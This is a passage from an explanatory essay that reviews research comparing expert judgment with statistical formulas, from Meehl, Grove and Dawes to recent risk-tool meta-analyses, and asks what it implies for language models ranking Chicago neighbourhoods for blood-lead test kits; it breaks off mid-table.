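# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and language models that allocate resources

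## Two ways of combining evidence, and the study that raised the question

Psychologists and sociologists have compared clinical and actuarial prediction since the 1920s. In clinical prediction a person judges from the evidence about a case what will happen, while in actuarial prediction a formula combines the same evidence by rule. Researchers then count how often each method was right. They have done this with prisoners up for parole, students starting college and patients about to receive treatment, and the formula has usually predicted as well as the person or better.

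In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (November 2025), Afane, Wang and Chen gave a related task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked models from three companies to distribute 1,000 blood-lead test kits for children among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, and did the same for New York City and Washington, D.C. The models often missed the neighbourhoods that the researchers' own formula ranked highest. The researchers attributed this partly to online articles the models had found, which described certain neighbourhoods as vulnerable without measuring anything. In their account, the models gave these descriptions more weight than the numbers.

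Psychologists have made much the same complaint about human experts for seventy years. If the two cases are alike, the older research should help predict how language models will divide a limited resource. Whether it does depends on what that research compared.

### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl (1920–2003), a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its present form. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which grew out of lectures he gave in 1947, he asked whether a clinician or a statistical rule, given the same facts about a person, better predicts what that person will do.

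Many psychologists of the time doubted that statistics could say anything about an individual. The computer scientist Recht (2025) recounts the dispute in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Gordon Allport, a psychologist of personality, argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he certainly will or certainly won't, and the causes lie in his own life. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the standard reply that if every patient were unique in that sense, the clinician would have nothing to go on either, since clinical experience consists of what happened to earlier patients. Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique but ended up closer to Hill.

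Meehl returned to the point late in his career with the psychologist William Grove. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) imagine a dictator who makes a prisoner play Russian roulette but lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The prisoner will play only once, and he will either live or die, but he would be mad to conclude that the odds don't matter.

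As Recht describes it, Meehl's question covers only decisions with a fixed collection of data and a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee breaks parole, and both methods are judged by their average success over many cases. But Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Handing out test kits involves prediction, even if a health department only wants to find and help children. A department that sends 150 kits to one neighbourhood and 20 to another is predicting that the first has more undetected cases. Grove and Meehl make a similar point in reply to therapists who say that they want to change behaviour, not predict it. They argue that nobody can choose an intervention without some belief about what it will bring about.

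Another common response is that sensible people use both methods. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where ideas can come from anywhere, but not for making a decision. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. Test kits can be divided, so a department can choose an allocation between an expert's and a formula's. But if it always splits the difference in the same proportion, it has adopted a new formula, with the expert's opinion as one of the inputs.

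### The evidence and the way of combining it

The dispute is about how to combine evidence, though people often take it to be about numbers against words, or tests against interviews. Meehl carefully separated the kind of evidence from the way someone combines it, since any of these kinds can be combined either clinically or actuarially. The examples below follow Grove and Meehl.

| | Combined in the head | Combined by a fixed rule |
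|---|---|---|
| **Test scores** | A psychologist studies a patient's profile on a personality test and forms an impression | An equation multiplies each test score by a set weight and adds up the results |
| **Interviews, histories and records** | A team discusses a social worker's case history and arrives at a view | Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck's tables predict delinquency from facts other than test scores |

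Experts can use test scores, and a formula can use the impressions an expert forms in an interview. For example, a scale that Wittman published in 1941 used 30 items, none of them a test score, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The items ranged from near-facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to heavily interpretive judgments, such as a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Even if that opinion is doubtful, a formula can weight it like any other item once the psychiatrist has written it down.

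The comparison therefore leaves the expert a large job. Somebody has to notice and record that a patient is withdrawn, or that the paint in a stairwell is flaking. Meehl questioned only the last step, combining all the recorded facts into one prediction.

The complaint about lead testing has to be that an article about a run-down neighbourhood received more weight than it deserved, since prose can also be used as evidence in a formula. A clerk could read a hundred such articles and mark each one 1 or 0 according to whether it reports peeling paint. The formula would give the mark some weight if neighbourhoods marked 1 later turned out to have more poisoned children. Language models make this sort of coding much easier, and Recht observes that they keep widening the range of material a statistical rule can use.

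### The terms in one small example

Take an invented town with four neighbourhoods and a health department that must decide where to send its test kits.

| Neighbourhood | Elevated results per 1,000 tests, this year | Children not yet tested | Formula's score | Nurse's rating | Elevated results per 1,000 children, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 40 | 60% | 70 | 80 | 36 |
| Eastgate | 30 | 70% | 65 | 40 | 28 |
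| Riverbank | 20 | 40% | 40 | 70 | 27 |
| Hilltop | 10 | 50% | 35 | 30 | 8 |

The first two columns of figures are **indicators**, measured quantities that the department uses to predict or rank. The **score** combines them into one number by a formula, which here adds the elevated results per 1,000 tests to half the percentage of untested children. Northside's score is 40 + 30 = 70.

This is **mechanical combination**, which means applying a fixed, explicit rule that gives the same answer no matter who applies it. Someone in the department picked the weight of one half. If the department had instead used ten years of records to find the weights that best predicted the following year's results, it would have an **actuarial rule**, which is a mechanical rule whose weights or rates come from past outcomes. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht's example is a tax credit that depends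 on income thresholds, which nobody derived from a forecast.

The department's senior nurse looks at the same two indicators, but she has also read a long newspaper article about derelict houses in Riverbank. She rates each neighbourhood's risk out of 100 and could not write down the rule she used to get from the evidence to the rating. Combining evidence informally in one's head like this is called **clinical judgment**. The word "clinical" comes from the psychology departments where the debate began and does not imply medicine. The "clinicians" in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed include members of parole boards and admissions committees. The newspaper article is a **narrative**, meaning prose about a person or place that contains no measurement of the risk in question. The **allocator** is the nurse if the department hands out kits according to her ratings, or the formula if the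 department follows its scores.

The nurse and the formula disagree about Eastgate and Riverbank. To settle who is right, we need a **criterion**, the later and independently observed outcome against which we check predictions. The last column of the table supplies it, because the town tests every child the following year. It is easy to overlook the need for independence. In Wittman's study, a staff meeting decided how well each patient had recovered after the psychiatric staff had made their own predictions, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the predictions influenced those decisions. A score also cannot serve as its own criterion, since a formula that ranks Northside first does not show that Northside has the most children with lead in their blood.

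There are two usual ways to measure success. The **hit rate** is the share of predictions that come true. Suppose the town calls a neighbourhood high-risk if more than 25 children in 1,000 have elevated results, and treats any score or rating above 50 as a prediction of high risk. Three of the four neighbourhoods, Northside, Eastgate and Riverbank, turn out to be high-risk. The formula missed only Riverbank, and the nurse missed only Eastgate. Both were right that Hilltop was not high-risk, so each has a hit rate of three in four.

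**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from 1 (a perfect match) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (one always falls in proportion as the other rises). The correlation with the criterion is 0.80 for the formula's scores and 0.81 for the nurse's ratings, which is practically the same.

Four neighbourhoods are far too few to prove anything, but they illustrate how two methods can disagree about half the cases and still predict equally well overall. The article drew the nurse's attention to a real problem in Riverbank, but she underrated Eastgate, which no article had covered.

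### Models that search before they answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training. With **retrieval**, it first searches for documents and then draws on them in its answer. Early systems fetched a few passages once. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes newer systems in which the model searches, reads and reasons about what it has found over many rounds.

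Several companies call a product of this kind "deep research". OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a mode of ChatGPT that works for tens of minutes on one request and writes a report from hundreds of online sources. Afane and colleagues tested the late 2025 versions of the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with two other modes. They told each model to rank neighbourhoods by the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the usual rate of elevated results per 1,000 tests and the share of residents with public health insurance. The prompt contained no figures for any of these, so the models had to search for them, and a search could turn up a magazine feature as well as a health department's tables.

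Meehl's comparison requires a **fixed case**, a case file settled in advance and given identically to every judge. With a fixed case, a wrong answer points to how the judge combined the evidence. When a model gathers its own evidence, it may rank West Englewood in Chicago too low because it gave the neighbourhood's figures too little weight, or because it never found them. Grove and Meehl excluded from their review any study in which the expert and the formula each had evidence the other lacked, because nobody could tell whether the method or the evidence had made the difference.

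### From experts to language models

The older research suggests an inference about language models. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts who combine evidence in their heads predict less well, on the whole, than formulas that combine the same evidence.
2. Experts fall further behind when they have narratives to consider as well.
3. Language models resemble experts in this respect.
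4. Therefore language models that have both scores and narratives will let the narratives outweigh the scores.

The first premise is the best supported, though "less well" needs qualifying because ties are common. Of the 136 studies in Grove and Meehl's review, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the expert. The second premise does not follow from these results. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, but the extra information seldom helped them enough to beat the formula. To find out whether it made their predictions worse, one would have to compare experts who have the narratives with similar experts who have only the indicators.

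The third premise extends the argument from people to machines, and it is far from obvious. A language model takes in prose and gives reasons in prose, much as the nurse might. But it is also a computer program, and Grove and Meehl counted as mechanical any program whose predictions are precisely reproducible. It could arguably go in either column of the table above.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them as stated. Experts might do worse with narratives because they overrate them, or because a longer file makes them less consistent, so that the nurse rates the same neighbourhood 70 on Monday and 50 on Friday. A language model could be inconsistent in the same way without favouring narratives. The conclusion follows only if "in this respect" means that models, like experts, give a narrative more weight than its value as a predictor warrants.

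## What comparisons of experts and formulas have found

For about a century, researchers have been testing the first premise, that experts generally predict less accurately than formulas given the same evidence. The earliest test Grove and Meehl knew of took place in Illinois prisons in the 1920s.

### Prisoners, students and patients

The sociologist Ernest Burgess wanted to predict which prisoners would break parole. He picked 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job. He weighted the facts equally, giving a man one point for each one that experts considered a good sign.

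Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, explained how to turn a count like this into a forecast using an "experience table." A researcher sorts past parolees into groups by their totals and records what share of each group broke parole. A new prisoner's forecast is his group's rate. The table at Joliet prison drew on 1,000 cases and had nine groups, with violation rates from 1.5% to 76%. Recht's head counts match those two rates, with one violator among the 68 men who had at least 16 good signs and 19 among the 25 men who had fewer than five. Illinois began using the technique in its parole work in 1933.

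Meehl's 1954 book compared prison psychiatrists' own forecasts with the count of good signs. Pollock reproduces the passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht gives different figures for the count, using ten good signs as the dividing line between predicted success and predicted failure.

| | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting failure |
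|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count, Meehl's figures | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's count, Recht's figures | 86% | 51% |

A lower dividing line would probably explain Meehl's figures, because the count would then forecast failure only for the worst risks and be right about them more often. In Meehl's version, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at spotting successes and much worse at spotting failures. In Recht's version, the count at least equalled both psychiatrists on both measures. In both versions, the psychiatrists had the advantage of being able to call a case doubtful and leave it out, while the count produced a forecast for every man.

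Burgess had an advantage too. He tested his count on the same men he had used to build it, which usually flatters a formula. Grove and Meehl think this made almost no difference, because he settled the list of facts beforehand, did not adjust any weights and had 3,000 cases. (Meehl's book says 1,000, which they correct.)

The next well-known comparison was fairer to the expert. In 1939 Theodore Sarbin followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation that Sarbin had worked out from an earlier group. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, divided up the same students and interviewed each one before classes began. They also had the clerk's two numbers, an interviewer's notes, several more tests, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about things like hobbies, siblings and the books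 at home.

For women, the counsellors' forecasts correlated 0.69 with first-term grades and the equation's correlated 0.70. For men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl reported no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant. The sample included only 73 men, so the gap is weak evidence either way. The counsellors knew much more than the clerk but got no measurable benefit from it, which is harder to explain away.

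A similar comparison at Harvard in 1936 bears more directly on whether narratives help prediction. Three members of the freshman dean's office forecast the grades of 100 students. They had the same high-school ranks and entrance-exam scores as the equation, but they also read letters of recommendation and each student's statement of why he had come to Harvard. All four sets of forecasts had correlations with the grades in the 0.60s. The equation ranked second, behind one dean by a margin too small to be meaningful. The letters evidently did not make the deans' forecasts much worse, but it is impossible to know whether they helped or hurt slightly, because no dean worked from the numbers alone.

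Some early studies found far larger gaps. Wittman's scale for electroshock patients, which included a psychiatrist's opinion on "anal" and "oral" character, correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. Across all 343 patients, the figures come to about 81% and 45%. The staff did this badly even though their forecasts had probably influenced later judgments of who had recovered.

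One of Meehl's examples shows that people can judge the relevant features of a case well but fail to combine them into a useful prediction. Skilled readers of social-work files rated several features of each client from the first interview. A crude index made from their ratings correlated 0.52 with later ratings of progress in 47 cases that had not been used to build it. The same readers also used the interviews to forecast each client's progress directly, but their forecasts were worthless and did not agree with one another.

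### Meehl's count

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he judged relevance. In all but one, the actuarial prediction was about as good as the clinician's or better. In 1955 the statistician Quinn McNemar showed that the test statistics in the exception were inflated, and Grove and Meehl say that it should have counted as a tie.

Meehl was more careful about this result than many who have since cited it. Nearly all the studies dealt with one of three outcomes: success in training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. He often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had tested an equation on the same cases they had derived it from, though about half of the studies with several variables also used weights that were clearly not the best available. He therefore declined to endorse Sarbin's sweeping generalisation and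 asked for further research into where each method works better.

Meehl also considered whether exceptional clinicians might outperform the formula. Only five of the studies reported results for individual clinicians. In one of the larger comparisons, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven did worse than the equation and three did better, though not significantly. Meehl pointed out that even in a group of equally mediocre guessers, someone will score highest by chance. To show that a clinician is better than the formula, researchers would have to test her on a second set of cases, and preferably a third.

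The book annoyed many clinicians and prompted many new comparisons. Grove and Meehl estimated that the two methods were about equally accurate in two fifths of the studies from those years, and that the actuarial method was significantly better in the other three fifths.

### Grove's 136 studies

Grove then tried to count every study that had compared experts with formulas. He and Meehl described the work in 1996, and he and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. It is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to one scale so that researchers can compare and pool them.

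Grove's team looked for every study published in English since the 1920s in which at least one person and at least one mechanical procedure had made predictions about human behaviour or health for the same individuals. Either could have extra information, provided it also had everything the other had. In practice, the extra information always went to the expert. The team dropped comparisons in which clinicians could decline the hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done. They kept 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms.

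These studies contained 617 comparisons, because many researchers had tried several formulas or several groups of judges. Grove took the median difference within each study as its result, so every study counted once. Otherwise, the overall result could have depended heavily on the work of the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who had compared novices and experts with a very large number of formulas for reading a single personality test.

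To put hit rates on a common scale, Grove used the arcsine transformation, which corrects for the fact that chance affects percentages near 50 more than percentages near 0 or 100. If the formula is right in a proportion *m* of cases and the expert in a proportion *c*, the difference between them is

arcsin √*m* − arcsin √*c*.

If a formula is right 60% of the time and an expert 50% of the time, the transformed difference is 0.886 − 0.785, or about 0.1. Grove chose 0.1 as the smallest difference that would count as a win, and he admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. In the middle of the accuracy range, a win requires a lead of nine or ten percentage points. To win against an expert who is right 80% of the time, a formula must be right about 87% of the time. Grove used a different transformation for correlations, where a correlation of roughly 0.57 is needed to win against one of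 0.50.

This standard is demanding. On the correlations given above, Sarbin's result for men would count as a win for the equation and his result for women as a tie. The median of the two differences is about 0.07, so the study as a whole would be a tie.

In the 2000 analysis, formulas predicted more accurately than experts in 63 studies, experts predicted more accurately in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The 1996 count differs by one study. If the two methods were equally good, experts should have done better in about half of the 71 studies that favored one method.

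Grove and Meehl suspect that experts matched the formulas in many of the tied studies only because the experts had more information. They also argue that when the two methods tie, the formula should be used because it is cheaper. Meehl once worked out that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate. The count of ties may also be too low, because Grove's team left out any study that reported only that the methods "did not differ significantly" and so gave no figures to convert. Most of those studies would presumably have added to the 65 ties.

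Grove had hoped to find where experts do best, but the eight studies in which they beat the formula had nothing obvious in common, in subject or profession. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance combined with the experts' extra information. Professional training made no real difference to how experts fared against the formula, and experience made little or none. Experts did no better against the formula in studies that gave them more information than it had, and they fell further behind when they had interview material. The kind of formula mattered somewhat, with equations that used fitted weights doing best and plain sums like Burgess's doing less well.

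These null results do not prove that experience is useless, because they come from comparing different studies, and those that used experienced professionals may have given them harder problems than those that used students. The results still make it difficult to argue that formulas did better because researchers compared them with unskilled judges.

A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that 52% of the 48 results in its main set favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. Ægisdóttir's team put the statistical method's gain in accuracy at 13%. They called the evidence "not overwhelming" and advised more moderation on both sides, whereas Grove and Meehl had called the literature almost perfectly consistent.

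### Were the contests fair?

The psychologist Robert Holt argued for decades that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. Researchers had fitted the formula to earlier cases with known outcomes, while the clinicians often had to forecast things they had never studied, such as course grades, without a chance to learn from their mistakes. Holt also thought that formulas received credit for clinicians' work, because someone who knows the subject has to decide what is worth measuring.

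Meehl had never disputed the last point, since his question was only about what happens after someone has collected the facts. Grove's findings on training and experience partly address the other points. If unfamiliarity had caused the gap, experienced clinicians should have narrowed it.

But experience without feedback may teach very little, and later research gives Holt's complaint some support. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited untrained people online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants, and told them after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right. They predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that American courts use. When Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 without that feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people. Parole board members rarely find out promptly,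 if at all, how their predictions turned out, so a test without feedback may understate how well people can predict in general but still match the board's working conditions quite well.

The quality of the older studies is a more serious problem, at least for crime. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the 46 studies of unaided judgment about offending used in nine earlier reviews, including Grove's and Ægisdóttir's. About two thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier. The team rated 89% of the 46 studies at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the method could have distorted the result.

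Many of these studies had not measured anyone's prediction. In 19 of the 46, researchers inferred the prediction from a legal decision, assuming, for instance, that an assessor who recommended releasing a patient considered him safe. But an assessor can have doubts about a patient and still recommend release if the law gives no grounds for holding him longer. Only 15 studies used an explicit judgment of risk, and only 12 compared judgment with a risk assessment tool on the same people. The conditions also differed, since most of the unaided judgments came from professionals during their ordinary work, while researchers filled in the structured ratings for research.

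All six reviews that drew a conclusion had favoured structured methods. But pooling 46 weak studies can give a precise answer that is wrong, and Viljoen's team said the field needed a new review limited to direct comparisons.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then carried it out in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments...?* They registered their methods in advance, which stops researchers from adjusting the analysis after seeing the results. They found 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgments, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than people did. The advantage remained after the team accounted for risk of bias, and it did not depend on the population, the setting or how researchers measured reoffending.

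This is the best evidence from any one field for the first premise, because it answers the objections the same group raised four years earlier. It also concerns a prediction that people find unusually hard and rarely get to check.

### Doctors at the bedside

Experts have done best against formulas in diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles, appendicitis and malaria. In each study, doctors and a statistical rule had assessed the same patients. The review included only rules that had been tested on a different population from the one used to derive them, so none had the advantage that Burgess gave his count. Sanders and her colleagues concluded that the rules were "rarely superior" to the doctors.

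They reached this conclusion using two measures, whereas Grove had used one. The first was the share of patients whom a method cleared, meaning that it classified them as free of the disease and spared them further tests. The second was the share of cleared patients who had the disease after all. A method can improve on either measure by becoming more or less cautious. In a study of 8,138 people with suspected clots in the lung, a rule called PERC cleared 24% of the patients, and about 1.3% of those it cleared had a clot. The doctors cleared 67%, and about 3.0% of those had a clot. Neither is more accurate in any simple sense, so a hospital would have to decide how many extra scans it is willing to pay for to avoid one missed clot.

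In 41 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors judged without seeing the rule's result. If a method wins by doing significantly better on one measure and no worse on the other, the rules won 7 of these comparisons, the doctors won 14, 16 were even, and in 4 each method was better on one measure. The doctors won some comparisons only because the rule was very cautious, but their other wins are harder to dismiss. For example, among 405 outpatients with suspected clots in the leg, the doctors and the rule cleared nearly the same share of patients, but 19% of those the doctors cleared had a clot, against 32% of those the rule cleared.

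One reason doctors hold their own when parole boards do not is that they examine the patient themselves, and can see and feel things the rule does not include. The study design may also have helped them. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, which made their work a little like using a formula and can improve a diagnosis by ensuring that they check the obvious. However, Sanders and colleagues found that most of the studies had weaknesses, and that the most common one probably favoured the rules, because the researchers who calculated a rule's result may already have known the patient's diagnosis.

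Grove and Meehl thought a formula moved to a new clinic was unlikely to lose enough accuracy to cancel a large lead over clinicians. That is reasonable, but in diagnosis the lead was often small or absent. A hospital that adopts a formula developed elsewhere therefore cannot assume the formula will be more accurate than the hospital's own doctors.

### The claim the record supports

The first premise, that experts "predict less well, on the whole" than formulas, is true of the average across studies but misleading about the typical study, since ties were slightly more common than wins for the formula. The formulas were also a select group, because somebody had chosen indicators with a known or likely connection to the outcome and then checked the predictions against what happened. Nobody has shown that a formula will match an expert whatever indicators and weights its author chooses. Almost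 all the evidence concerns individual people, so a claim about neighbourhoods extrapolates from it.

When researchers have tested a formula against experts on the same cases, and the experts had at least the same information, the formula has usually predicted about as well as the experts or better. It was clearly better in a little under half of the studies Grove reviewed and clearly worse in about one in seventeen. Doctors making diagnoses have done fairly well against such formulas, though, so the pattern may not hold for them.

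## Why a simple formula usually matches or beats an expert

The findings about parole boards and admissions committees apply to language models only if the same causes are present. Researchers have proposed that experts judge the same evidence differently from one day to the next, that they give it the wrong weights, and that the usual way of scoring predictions favours anyone who follows a rule. These explanations might not all apply to a language model.

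### Inconsistent judgment

Psychologists separate inconsistency from other kinds of error with the **lens-model equation**, which dates from 1964. It applies to a judge who has predicted the outcomes of many cases from the same list of indicators. A researcher fits two weighted sums of those indicators, one as close as possible to the actual outcomes and the other as close as possible to the judge's predictions. The correlation *r* between the judge's predictions and the outcomes is then

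*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how well any weighted sum of these indicators could predict.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the formula fitted to those predictions. It measures how closely the judge sticks to one set of weights.
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas. It is high if the judge's weights work much like the best ones.
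- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something true that a weighted sum misses, such as that two symptoms are dangerous only in combination.

Suppose a nurse has a *G* of 0.9, an *R*ₑ and an *R*ₛ of 0.7, and a *C* of 0. Her predictions correlate 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44 with the outcomes. A clerk then fits a formula to her past ratings and uses it in her place. The formula always applies her weights, so *R*ₛ becomes 1, the second term of the equation stays at 0, and the correlation rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The clerk can build the formula without knowing any outcomes. To beat it, the nurse would need a *C* above about 0.37. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives an average *C* of about 0.08 from earlier research.

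Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on real judges. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients (11 scores each) and rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's output with the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's output correlated 0.31. The formula beat the psychologist it was fitted to in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists 79% of the time.

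Replacing the psychologists with models of themselves produced a reliable but small gain. On the average values Goldberg reports, perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the correlation, while discarding what the psychologists knew beyond a weighted sum subtracted about 0.05. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. The models closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologists and that formula, so inconsistency cannot have been the psychologists' main problem on this task.

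Later results vary. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled studies of this kind and found that models of judges did better than the judges overall, with no clear difference between experts and novices. Most of the differences between model and judge were small, but when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, the models did worse than the judges by between 0.14 and 0.19. The way the data are scaled can also change which does better. In a 1976 study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting financial ratios that had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the models beat their officers.

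Averaging several judges also removes inconsistency. The mean rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula fitted to one psychologist's ratings, and fitting a formula to the mean did not improve it. Goldberg considered this an extremely inefficient use of psychologists, who would all have to read every profile. Anyone can easily put the same question to a language model 29 times. But runs of one model mostly share the same biases, so averaging them removes less bias than averaging psychologists, whose different biases partly cancel out.

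This cause depends on a judge who treats like cases differently, and *R*ₛ measures that imperfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues call it consistency, while Goldberg calls it the judge's linear predictability, which is more accurate. If the formula fitted to the nurse's ratings contains only the health department's two indicators, the extra points she gave Riverbank after reading about its derelict houses lower her *R*ₛ just as a headache would. If the article told her something true about lead, *C* goes up and she regains some of the lost accuracy. A low *R*ₛ can therefore come from an erratic judge or from one who steadily follows something outside the formula. To find out which, a researcher has to give the same judge the same case twice. Language models often give somewhat different answers when this is done, because they usually pick their words partly at random. Yet a model that gave the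 same answer every time could still have a low *R*ₛ if it was following the articles.

### Rough weights are usually good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first explained the success of these models much as Goldberg had. In 1971 he wrote that judges follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that a formula extracts those principles. Dawes (1972) retracted this in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to try formulas with randomly generated weights, and on average they predicted about as well as the models of experts, or better.

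Dawes and Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974. They put all the indicators on a common scale and oriented each one so that higher values predicted higher outcomes. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each of five tasks. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the average correlations with the outcome.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
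|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, Goldberg's data | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

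Random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task, and equal weights did better than both. Equal weights beat random ones because the formula with equal weights is, in effect, the average of thousands of random formulas, and an average of many imperfect predictions correlates better with the outcome than those predictions do individually. Averaging helped Goldberg's panel of 29 for the same reason.

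Equal weights even beat fitted weights on three tasks. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases per indicator before fitting weights, but the Illinois data had 90 students and 10 indicators, or nine per indicator. With so few cases, a fitted formula partly reflects chance patterns in the sample. Wainer (1976) points out in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the data.

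With 861 patients, fitted weights were clearly better, at 0.46 against 0.34. But Goldberg had also devised a formula that adds three of the 11 scores and subtracts two others, and it reached 0.44. It also weights its scores equally, so nearly all of the improvement could come from choosing the right five. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that success depends on picking the right indicators and then adding them up. In their random formulas, only the sizes of the weights were random, because a person had already chosen the indicators and decided whether to add or subtract each one.

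An example with two indicators shows why the sizes of the weights matter so little. If one department ranks neighbourhoods by *A* + 2*B* and another by 2*A* + *B*, with both indicators on the same scale, the correlation between their scores is (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ), where ρ is the correlation between *A* and *B*. When the indicators are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.80, even though each department doubles a different indicator. When the indicators correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.93, because a neighbourhood that ranks high on one tends to rank high on the other. When the indicators correlate at −0.5, the scores correlate at only 0.50, and the choice of weights has a large effect on who gets the kits.

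Wainer calculated how much accuracy equal weights give up. Take three unrelated indicators whose ideal weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The ideal formula would account for about 81% of the variation in the outcome on average, and giving every indicator a weight of 0.5 would account for 75%. (Wainer's printed formula makes the loss half as large, because it leaves out a factor of two.)

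Dawes thought that experts do no better than formulas with rough weights because people are good at choosing and coding evidence but bad at combining measurements in different units. An admissions committee may have to compare an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. To do this well, its members would need to know how widely each number varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, but few do. In a 1972 study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded predicted survival.

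Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tried to separate the effect of bad weights from the effect of inconsistent ones. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had rated every candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights in two ways, each repeated 10,000 times. The consistent version used the same random weights for all candidates in a run, while the inconsistent version used a new set for each candidate.

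| Correlation with later job performance | Financial company | Food retailer, 1980s | Food retailer, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
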